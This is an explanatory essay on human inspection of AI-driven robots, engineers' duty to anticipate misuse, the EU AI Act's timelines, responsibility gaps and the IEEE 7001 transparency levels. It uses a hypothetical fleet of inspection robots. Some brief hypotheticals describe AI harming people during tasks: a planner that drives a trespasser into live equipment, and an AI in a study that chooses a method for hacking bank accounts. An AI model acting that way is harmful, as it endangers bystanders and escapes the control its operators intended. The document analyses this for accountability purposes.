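# Human inspection of algorithms and the engineer's duty to anticipate misuse of AI and robots

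## What engineers are asked to do, and who asks it

People who design AI systems and robots are expected to make it possible for others to examine how a system reaches its decisions. They are also expected to anticipate how people could misuse what they build, and to do something about it. Research councils, parliaments and engineering societies have put both expectations in writing since about 2010, and the European Union has made parts of them law. The texts use the same terms, but their requirements are rather different.

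A hypothetical company is building 1,000 four-legged robots to inspect industrial sites. Each robot walks around a refinery or substation, photographing gauges and looking for leaks. It has cameras, a payload rail (a metal track along its back where customers can bolt on equipment such as a gas sensor) and a language model that plans its tasks. When a supervisor types a request to check the pumps on level two, the model turns it into a route and a list of things to photograph. The company faces two questions. If a robot does something odd, can anyone find out why? And besides inspection, what will people use 1,000 walking cameras with mounting rails for?

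### The basic terms

Suppose a robot at a chemical plant leaves its route halfway through a round, goes down a staircase and stops in a loading bay, where a driver falls over it.

Inspection here means a person examining a robot to learn how it works or why it acted as it did. It does not include inspections that robots carry out, such as checking a pipe. The person may examine the robot's behaviour, records, documents, code or internals. For example, a safety officer might review that morning's camera frames to learn why a robot took a staircase. An engineer might run the same frames through the robot's software again to see whether it still chooses the staircase.

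Transparency is whatever makes inspection possible. It depends partly on whether the machine stored the plan and partly on whether the company will hand it over. A robot that saves everything to an encrypted file is not transparent to the driver's lawyer if the company refuses to open the file. Traceability is the narrower requirement that someone can reconstruct a past decision from stored records.

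An explanation is an account of a decision, given to a person. The safety officer might type in a question about the staircase and be told that something was blocking the walkway. That may be true, or it may be a plausible sentence that the language model produced afterwards, with little connection to whatever produced the route. Someone still has to check it against the frames and the stored plan, so a robot that explains itself fluently can be quite hard to inspect.

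Much of the difficulty comes from the learned model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training process has set. An ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote, such as the robot's rule to walk to the dock when its charge is below 15%, and an engineer can find the line of code for that rule. The robot's planner is a learned model, so it has no line of code that sent the robot downstairs.

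Misuse is use outside the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states in the system's documents. These include promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act. A brochure that advertises a robot for walking a fence line at night could therefore make guard duty part of the intended purpose, even if the manual doesn't list it.

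Some misuse is careless. A shift manager straps a toolbox to the robot's rail because the lift is broken, or sends the robot across a public car park because that route is shorter, and it films everyone on the way. Other misuse is malicious. Someone bolts a weapon to the rail, or steals a supervisor's password to follow a colleague around the site. The difference mostly affects what the company can do about the misuse. A load sensor and a clear warning will probably stop the careless manager, but a malicious user will look for a way round them. Motive matters less to what the company should have foreseen. The legal term is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it without reference to motive, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.

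### Voluntary principles, 2010 to 2019

The best-known rules for robots are still those from Isaac Asimov's science fiction of the 1940s: a robot may not injure a human, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. In September 2010, two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences, who drafted principles for real robots. The principles went online in 2011 and appeared in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The group's main objection to Asimov's laws was that they tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people, when humans design and use them. The group therefore wrote five rules for designers, builders and users.

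The group was realistic about misuse and so demanded fairly little of designers. Tools have more than one use, a knife can spread butter or stab someone, and a creative user could probably turn any robot to violence. The group's rule was therefore that nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except for national security. The site robot easily meets this rule because its rail is designed for gas sensors, even though it would also hold a gun. Boden and colleagues went somewhat further in their commentary on the other rules. They noted that users may make robots do things their designers did not foresee, that designers sometimes have to think ahead because robots may learn and adapt, and that makers need processes to show that their robots are secure, as far as possible, against hackers.

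The principles contain surprisingly little about why a robot acted as it did. Under the transparency rule, designers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable people, and anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out that it is a machine. Another rule is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one Britain keeps for cars. After the accident in the loading bay, the driver would therefore know whom to approach for compensation but nothing about the staircase. The group generally favoured open-source software, but they worried about what "script kiddies", amateur hackers who run other people's tools, would do with robots, and they did not settle whether openness should have limits. They did not intend the rules as "hard-and-fast laws", though the British Standards Institution incorporated them into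 BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots.

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), sets out the demand for a traceable decision in full. Its annex contains a "Licence for Designers", which lists what designers should do. Two items apply directly to the staircase. Designers should make sure that others can reconstruct and trace the robot's decision-making steps, and they should develop tracing tools at the design stage, with different levels of detail for experts, operators and users. The timing matters because investigators cannot recover the planner's plans after the accident if nobody built it to save them. The European Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records the machine's operations and the logic behind its decisions, and it wanted source code, input data and construction details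 to be available to investigators when needed.

In the body of the resolution, members held that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that humans can comprehend, but the annex calls only for tools that help to explain a robot's behaviour, "even if limited". The annex's requirement is much more realistic for a robot with a learned planner. The maker can save the frames, the plan and the motor commands with ordinary engineering, but turning the planner's numbers into something a safety officer can follow is a research problem that the maker cannot promise to solve by the delivery date.

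The Parliament's clearest prohibition on misuse is in the companion "Licence for Users", which forbids users to modify a robot so that it functions as a weapon. The closest duty for designers is to analyse how predictable the robot and the people around it are, including possible human failures. That duty would cover human error more readily than deliberate misuse.

None of this was binding. The licences were model texts, not permits that a designer could lose. The Parliament labelled the annex's code of conduct for robotics engineers voluntary, and the resolution as a whole only asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to put forward a directive. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who had helped to write the British principles, regretted in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) that the press had focused on a different idea in the draft, legal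 personhood for robots. He especially welcomed the tracing tools.

Winfield was also the founding chair of the committee that wrote the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society. Its first edition came out in 2019. Some of the agreement among the British workshop, the Parliament and IEEE comes from the same roboticists bringing their view from one meeting to the next, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than if three separate bodies had reached that view independently. The Parliament's code even repeats the British group's formula that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

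The IEEE volunteers did add detail. They defined a transparent system as one where it is possible to discover how and why it made a particular decision or, for a robot, acted the way it did. They then asked who needs to discover this, and gave different answers for different people:

- The user of a care or domestic robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that button", which makes the robot explain the action it just took.
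- A certification agency needs the underlying algorithms and an account of how the maker verified them.
- An accident investigator needs secure storage of sensor and internal data, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder. Such an event recorder is a device or program that stores a system's inputs, decisions and actions for later investigation.

The site robot probably needs all of these, and each is a separate piece of work. A button that returns a sentence does not help the investigator if the robot has no recorder. Unlike the British and Parliament texts, the IEEE text warns that transparency may take a significant share of the resources for developing a system.

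The transparency principle is that the basis of a decision should "always be discoverable". But under the principle on operators' competence, the document also acknowledges that machine-learning systems might not leave a clear record of the steps that led to their current state, and that operators may lack the access or expertise to read whatever records exist. The transparency principle is best read as a goal for designers, since existing systems may not meet it.

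The principle on misuse has a similar gap between its headline and its content. The headline is that creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks", deliberate or accidental. No maker of a walking robot with a camera could comply with that literally. But a company can follow the recommendation underneath, which is to know the methods of misuse and design the system to minimise the opportunity for them. For the robot, someone has to consider before production what else could be mounted on its rail. Neither the British rule on weapons nor the Parliament's ban on weapon conversion gives the designer that job as directly.

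*Ethically Aligned Design* was voluntary too. It offers guidance and carries a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position. Engineering and computing societies make separate demands through professional codes, the rules of conduct they set for their members.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It bans some practices, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, requires openness about certain others, and leaves the rest alone. The duties for high-risk systems made parts of the earlier proposals law, and include record-keeping and a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse.

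The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers, terms that the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The robot company is a provider, even if it bought the language model from another firm, and the refinery that runs the robots is a deployer. A hobbyist who uses a second-hand robot privately is neither, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. An engineer employed by the company is normally neither, so the duties fall mostly on employers rather than on the designers whom the British group, the Parliament and the IEEE volunteers addressed.

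A system can count as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is part of a product regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start of the duties for both kinds of system.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
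| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

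The official reason for the delay was that the supporting measures were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards on how providers should comply. When the timeline was last updated, on 21 October 2026, one such standard, on quality management, had come out that month and the rest were still in development. The timeline gives the same dates for high-risk systems as the amending regulation.

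For the robot company the table is slightly misleading, because a robot is a machine and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, describes this as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. That seems right. Until the text exists, the company can know roughly what its duties will cover, but not their exact wording.

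It is also uncertain how much of the robot these duties will cover. They apply to AI that is itself the regulated product or a safety component, and high-risk status also depends on whether an outside body must assess the product. A vision system that halts the robot in front of a person is clearly a safety component. The planner is harder to classify. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation, legislators excluded AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience from the term "safety function", which seems to describe a program that plans inspection rounds. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a planner failure could endanger the driver in the loading bay.

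The separate treatment of machines covers only AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. If the company sold the robots to recognise people by their faces at a distance, that would be a listed use, and the AI Act's own duties would apply from 2 December 2027. But if the company lawfully put one unit on the market before that date, it could go on selling units of the same type without the new obligations until it significantly changed the design. A single sale in November 2027 could therefore cover the other 999 robots. A company that keeps replacing its planning model with a newer one could lose this grace period quickly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

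## When an engineer is answerable for what others do with a system

The AI Act places its duties mostly on companies. It does not settle whether the engineer who designed the payload rail is morally answerable for what a buyer mounts on it.

Suppose a security contractor buys one of the 1,000 robots, writes "perimeter inspection" on the order form and bolts a remotely triggered gun to the rail. A guard then shoots a trespasser with it. The guard and the contractor are responsible for the shooting. Is anyone at the robot company also responsible?

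Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for a harm. Roughly, the person must have been able to know that their action could lead to the harm, and must have had some control over whether it happened. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) calls these the epistemic condition and the control condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) splits control into two requirements, that the person's action was causally connected to the outcome and that the person was free to act differently.

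The engineer had never heard of this contractor, but she knew that anything with the right clamps fits the rail, and it takes little imagination to think of a gun. Knowing the type of misuse seems to be enough to make her answerable, just as someone who leaves a loaded rifle in a playground is answerable without knowing which child will pick it up.

The engineer had a good deal of control over the rail's design, though none over what the guard did. She could have given the rail a connector that supplies power only to approved payloads, or asked for one and been overruled. She probably had no say in the sale. So she partly meets both conditions, and the dispute is about whether that is enough to make her answerable.

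A company partly chooses how much it knows about the misuse of its system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes committed through AI agents, suggests that records of internal testing or red-teaming (attacking one's own product to find its weaknesses) could show that developers knew of certain crimes. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by not testing its system. The knowledge condition therefore has to cover what a reasonably careful engineer would have found out, as well as what this engineer knew.

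### The argument that tools are neutral

The company's best defence is that the rail does nothing by itself and can hold a gas sensor as easily as a gun, and that the guard decided to fire.

The legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated this defence most exactly. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, quotes their rule that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person who means to exploit the situation, and is not acting in concert with the first, normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. Lawyers call the second act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act, and say that it breaks the chain of causation. The guard knew what he was doing, nobody forced him, and he had no arrangement with the robot company, so on this test the company is not criminally responsible.

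*Novus Actus and Beyond* traces the formula to the view that if the guard's own will governs an act, the act cannot also be somebody else's doing. The view is appealing because adults are responsible for their own actions, and if makers answered for every use of their products, nobody could sell kitchen knives.

The company would help its case less than it might expect by adding that the contractor would have found another robot anyway. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, considers someone who sells a killer the gun he uses, when the killer could have got one elsewhere. Under the usual legal test, the sale was not a cause, because the killing would have happened without it. Hart and Honoré preferred a test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The sale passes that test, and though they were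 reluctant to accept this result, it seems right if we describe the outcome in enough detail. The rail contributed to this shooting, from this robot, even if a garden cart would have served for a different shooting.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the formula. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act, and he proposed that the more expectable an act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* interprets him as saying that an act can be expectable either because it is the sort of thing people do or because the first person had special information about the second. A question on the order form about how much recoil the rail can absorb would be special information. Intention matters too, so the guard's free choice would hardly excuse the company if it had secretly shaped the rail to take a gun.

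Feinberg's approach is a matter of degree, and some of it favours the company. He also asked how strong a push the first person gave, and a rail gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. *Causation in the Law* similarly distinguishes giving others a reason to do something from merely giving them an opportunity, and places more of the risk on whoever gives the reason. It does mention a government department that was legally responsible when young offenders on its outing vandalised some yachts, but the department had custody of the offenders, and the robot company has no such control over its customers.

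So the intervening act probably shifts most of the blame for the shooting away from the company, but it does much less to excuse the design. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, foreseeability matters because a result that someone can foresee gives them a reason not to act in a way that leads to it. The engineer had that reason when she was drawing the rail, before there was a contractor or a guard, and the guard's choice two years later cannot change that.

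Donald Gotterbarn, who writes on computing ethics, argues that computing professionals use the misconception that their work is ethically neutral to justify a narrow focus on the technical puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a programmer who wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole and did not consider that a patient might be underneath. A technician set the device to tabletop height and it crushed a patient. Because this was an accident, the example shows that a designer must think about a system's surroundings but offers little guidance on malicious users.

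A better example for misuse is the alcohol lock, which makes a driver pass a breath test before the car will start. It makes drunk driving much harder and leaves other uses of the car alone. Some drivers got past early versions with an air pump, so the lock plainly affected what people did without determining it. The robot's rail is similar. If it has an open power socket and a published software command for triggering attachments, mounting a gun might take a morning. If its connector recognises only approved payloads, the same job might take a skilled person some weeks. Both designs carry a gas sensor equally well. The engineer has to choose between them, and the choice affects how many people will manage the conversion.

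How far engineers are answerable for what others do with a system depends partly on where their company sells it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirsten Martin argues that a company that sells a system into a particular context takes on responsibility for the ethical implications of using it there, because it knows the design decisions and chose the market. A company that sells robots to armed security firms should therefore expect the firms to arm them. Martin's argument gives less guidance on uses outside the chosen market. The encyclopedia leaves open whether phone makers should have anticipated that people would use their products in roadside bombs.

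### Many hands

So far we have treated the company as one engineer. In practice, one person draws the rail, another specifies the connector, a third writes the command that triggers attachments, a supplier provides the language model, a salesperson accepts the order and a manager sets the deadline. Each does something small and fairly ordinary. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for what, which is known as the problem of many hands.

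The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator, used to cryptic error messages, ignored them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

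Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in public office in a 1987 book on political ethics. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum cites his chapter and lists many hands as the first of four barriers to holding people to account for computer systems. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, even a flaw that lets anyone on the site network log in as a supervisor. The third is blaming the computer. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company keeps its rights in the software but disclaims responsibility in the licence for what the software does.

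*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the barriers in the age of machine learning. It explains that she had relied on Feinberg's account of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm they caused through a faulty action. Many hands make it hard to see who caused the harm, and talk of bugs makes it hard to see that anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer hides the people altogether. Ownership without liability lets the owner refuse to answer for the harm even when everyone can see who is to blame.

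Blaming the computer has become easier since 1996, because a robot with a language model produces sentences about what it is going to do, which makes "the robot decided" sound like an explanation. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that calling a system autonomous ends the inquiry too early. People set the permissions, designed the training process and authorised the deployment that any such decision depends on.

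When many people contribute to a system, blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish calls this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The person blamed is usually the nearest operator, who had little control over the system. At the refinery, this would be the supervisor on shift.

### The five rules

In March 2010 a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began drafting a short statement on these problems. About 50 people had helped to write it by the time Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, described it to IT professionals. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, reproduce version 27, which has five rules. In outline:

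1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use it.
2. Shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. One person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved, and each answers for the effects that he or she could reasonably have foreseen.
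3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can design, deploy or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical system around it, meaning the people, customs, laws and infrastructure it works with.
5. People who design, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

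The second rule matters most because it prevents a person's responsibility from shrinking as more people become involved. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, each member of a team of 20 could bear only a twentieth of it, and hiring more people or bringing in the contractor would reduce everyone's share. The rule ties each person's responsibility to what that person could foresee, so people are not all equally responsible. A salesperson who read a question about recoil could foresee more than the supplier of the language model.

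The rule resembles how common-law courts already treat causation. According to *Causation in the Law*, by default everyone who made a substantial causal contribution has full causal responsibility, and each can be liable for all of the damages. If someone hires a killer, for example, the killer's contribution to the death is just as large as if he had acted alone. The entry suggests that people are tempted to divide responsibility because the damages are a finite sum, which makes the contributions seem finite too.

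People seem to judge differently in practice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much each was a cause and how much each was to blame. When the user ordered the hacking, the version closest to the guard and his gun, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62) and far more to blame (87 against 47). When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the AI got the higher ratings. When the story included the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI did not.

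People therefore seem to treat responsibility as partly zero-sum, at least between a developer and a user. Carro and Lagnado set out to describe how people judge, so the result doesn't count against the second rule. But it suggests that the company and the contractor can each often reduce their own blame by pointing to the other.

Grodzinsky and colleagues also expect more of the user than the third rule requires. They say someone who plans to use an artifact for an unintended purpose should ask its creator first. That is reasonable for a refinery that wants to mount an unusual sensor, but the contractor with the gun is unlikely to ask.

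### Machines that nobody can fully predict

In the gun case, a person aimed and fired. Suppose instead that the contractor leaves the gun off and gives the planner a task it has never been given before, keeping people out of a substation yard. The planner repeatedly sends the robot towards a trespasser until he backs into live equipment. Nobody asked for that, and nobody at the company or the contractor could have predicted it.

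In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a responsibility gap. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his definition, in which the traditional ways of assigning responsibility fail because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". He argued that a learned model changes its behaviour through training, so its makers can neither foresee nor control what it does in a particular situation, and therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons.

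*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts responses to the responsibility gap into three groups. Fatalists think nobody can close it, deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it, and a range of constructive proposals falls in between. The simplest objection, from Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), is that somebody decided to deploy a system that nobody could predict. Any gap would result from that decision and from the failure to assign responsibility for it, rather than inevitably from complex technology.

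This objection is largely persuasive in the substation case. The company did not know what the planner would do with a trespasser, but it could easily have recognized that, and it could have blocked tasks outside inspection. The objection is weaker where a company tested carefully, had good grounds for confidence and was still wrong. In that case, nobody may deserve much blame for the harm. The same happens with bridges and medicines, and people do not usually conclude that nobody is responsible for making them properly.

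Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the problem consists of four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The division is useful because a remedy for one gap may leave another open. For example, an event recorder could help the company explain to the trespasser's family what happened in the yard, but still leave them with nobody to blame. The gap in active responsibility arises before any accident, when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

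Their remedy builds on Santoni de Sio's earlier work with Jeroen van den Hoven on "meaningful human control". One of its requirements, which they call tracing, is that at least one person should have enough knowledge and moral awareness to answer for what the system does. Their example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsibility at the moment of the crash but decided earlier to drink. Similarly, before the robot acts, somebody must have enough information to decide whether its planner should accept a task like guarding a yard.

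*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises John Danaher's view that some responsibility gaps are worth having because they can relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. That argument might apply if a robot lost its footing on a gantry and could only fall towards one worker or another. It has little bearing on a company that skipped a test to meet a delivery date, because that choice was not tragic.

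Most of the recent replies move further from Matthias. *AI and Responsibility* argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective, such as a company, can be responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, locate the problem in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* grants that some gaps exist and asks whether people could close them by taking responsibility for the harm. A robot company could announce that it will answer for whatever the planner does, but it is less clear whether that would make the company blameworthy or only show that it is willing to pay.

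### Blame, liability and the duty to take care

Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for three things. Blame is a judgment about the past and requires that someone did wrong. Liability is a legal burden, such as paying compensation or accepting punishment. The duty to take care concerns what someone should do now, and it applies even if nothing goes wrong.

Liability and blame often fall on different people. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of an employer who is liable for employees' wrongs without having contributed to them. A user's wrongdoing also does not always free the developer of liability. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on AI and legal fault, argues that a malicious prompt can displace the developer as the legal cause of a harm, but that the developer may still bear some liability for negligently building a tool so easy to exploit.

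Nissenbaum objected to liability because once a court has found someone to pay, no one else has to answer for the harm, so each person has an incentive to look for an excuse. She wanted everyone connected with the outcome to be accountable. Gotterbarn, following John Ladd, distinguished negative responsibility, which is about avoiding blame, from positive responsibility, a forward-looking obligation to consider the consequences for others and minimise foreseeable harm. Positive responsibility applies whether or not anyone is later held to account.

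Duty, blame and liability don't always go together in the case of the rail. If the engineer never thinks about weapons and no buyer ever fits one, there is nothing to blame her for afterwards and nobody to compensate, but she still failed in her duty. If she designs a good lock and the contractor spends a month defeating it, she has done her duty and deserves no blame, though a court might conceivably make her employer pay. Duty is the most useful of the three to a working engineer, because she can act on it before anyone settles the argument about responsibility gaps.

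### How much an engineer has to anticipate

Under IEEE's version of the duty, creators were to guard against "all potential misuses", but nobody can list them all. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), including Matthias and Alan Winfield, tried to indicate the range in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. Their examples of malicious users include militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and unethical AI safety researchers. Misuse may also require no technical skill. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation, and took it offline 16 hours later because people had taught it to make objectionable statements. Some misuse is hardly malicious. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who learn that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it, until annoyed passengers complain and someone disables the safeguard in response.

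Even a complete list would not make the demand achievable, because preventing one misuse can enable another. If the robot keeps a detailed log of who sent it where, the company can catch a supervisor who uses it to follow a colleague, but the log also records where the colleague goes. Preventing every misuse would probably make the robot unusable.

Some philosophers would hold makers responsible for what others do with their systems. Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility assigns full responsibility by default to everyone causally relevant to an outcome, whatever they intended, although other considerations can override the default. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses people who build AI tools for attacking computer systems, raises the difficulty that tool-makers are ordinarily responsible only if they could reasonably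 foresee the consequences and had enough power to prevent them. Holding them responsible for what diligent people could not have foreseen would mean judging them by a standard they could not have met at the time.

IEEE's demand survives only as a duty of reasonable care. Engineers are answerable only for misuse they could have foreseen, and what they can foresee changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. Batya Friedman asked whether he was negligent, given how little experience anyone had with worms. Nobody could offer that excuse today. The maker of a walking robot also couldn't claim to be surprised if someone fitted it with a gun, since the British research councils' group warned years ago that users could turn almost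 any robot to violence.

Once a harm is foreseeable, the engineer's responsibility also depends on how severe it would be, what prevention would cost and whether somebody else is better placed to prevent it. Suppose the approved-payload connector adds €30 to each robot, or €30,000 for all 1,000, and halves the chance that someone will be shot from one of them during the fleet's life. If that chance was 1 in 50, the company pays €3 million for each shooting it can expect to prevent. If it was 1 in 5,000, the company pays €300 million. The engineer has no data to tell her which is closer, so she cannot decide from this calculation alone. It does show that a cheap measure can be worth taking against a fairly unlikely death, and that an expensive measure is rarely worth taking against minor damage such as scratched paint.

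The last consideration is the easiest to abuse. A refinery can cancel a stolen password faster than the robot's maker can, so the maker may reasonably leave passwords to the site, provided that it supplies the means to cancel them. It cannot leave the connector to the site, because no refinery can redesign it. Nor can the maker rely on a check that its own design defeats. *Operational Agency* argues that if a developer's architecture keeps users from seeing what the system is doing, their failure to step in does not excuse the developer. The engineer also cannot rely on a check that she knows nobody performs. If she has visited three sites and found the supervisor's password taped to the charging dock at each, she can no longer count on customers to control passwords.

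## Deciding who may inspect what

Customers, courts and safety agencies can check a robot only if the company gives them access, and what they need to see depends on why they are checking it.

### Reasons for inspecting a system

To find the fault after the accident in the loading bay, the company's engineer needs that morning's camera frames and the exact version of the planner that was running. With both, she can change one thing at a time, such as by editing a trolley out of a frame, and see whether the robot still takes the stairs. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, count such debugging among the main reasons for making robots transparent, alongside accountability, informed consent and public trust.

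An accident investigator needs to know what happened in one building on one morning. The manual explains how the robots usually plan a round, but not whether this robot's front camera was working at 9:14. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), a draft standard for event recorders, such an investigation is difficult if not impossible without data from a recorder.

Other people want to contest a decision. Suppose the company also sells software that scores maintenance workers from the robots' photographs, and the refinery formally warns one man because of his low score. He needs to know which photographs lowered his score and how the software calculated it. *The Right to Explanation in AI*, which discusses a Quebec law on automated decisions in health care, treats clear and easily understood information as part of adequate transparency. By that standard, a page of plain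 language would help the worker more than the complete source code.

A certification agency wants to check the maker's claims. If the maker promises in its brochure that the robot stops for anyone within two metres, the agency needs the test results, the test conditions and preferably a robot to try for itself. The recording from the loading bay is little help in checking that promise for 1,000 robots in all weathers, because it covers only one robot on one morning.

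### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for matching what a company discloses to the people who need it. It came out on 4 March 2022 and is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Under this definition, a truthful log does not make the system transparent to a worker who can't read it.

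The standard covers five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Testers decide only whether the feature a level requires is present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened robot scales for two of the groups. They left level 5 for users undefined, so the version in the table below comes from a slightly later draft, which Schor, Norval and colleagues tested on designers in *Mind The Gap* (2024).

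| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
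| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the robot just did | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another. The users' levels do not, so a company may offer a simulation without a manual.

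For the other three groups, Winfield and colleagues illustrate some of the levels with two invented products, a robot teddy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner. For the public, a robot reaches level 1 if people can easily tell that it is a machine, and level 2 if they can see where its sensors are and its maker publishes what data it stores. At level 2, certifiers get a description of the system and of how its maker validated it, and at level 3 they get a simulation. Higher levels may require source code, everything needed to repeat the maker's tests and, for a system that learns, details of where its training data came from. Lawyers get evidence about the company: certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, a process of ethical governance at level 3 and complete audit trails for all of these at level 4.

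A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The site robot would therefore comply on the strength of its manual, even with no recorder at all. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want makers to give the level for every group. They also want makers to choose the levels through a risk assessment and to justify the ones they leave out. The vacuum cleaner's maker stops at level 3 for investigators because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. The robot company can't use that excuse, because its planner is a learned model. A reasonable set of targets might be:

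| Group | Target | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and other users | 1, 2 and 3 | A manual, a simulated site to practise on, and a button that retrieves the plan behind the last action |
| Workers and passers-by | 2 | Visible markings on the cameras and a public notice of what the robot films and who keeps the footage |
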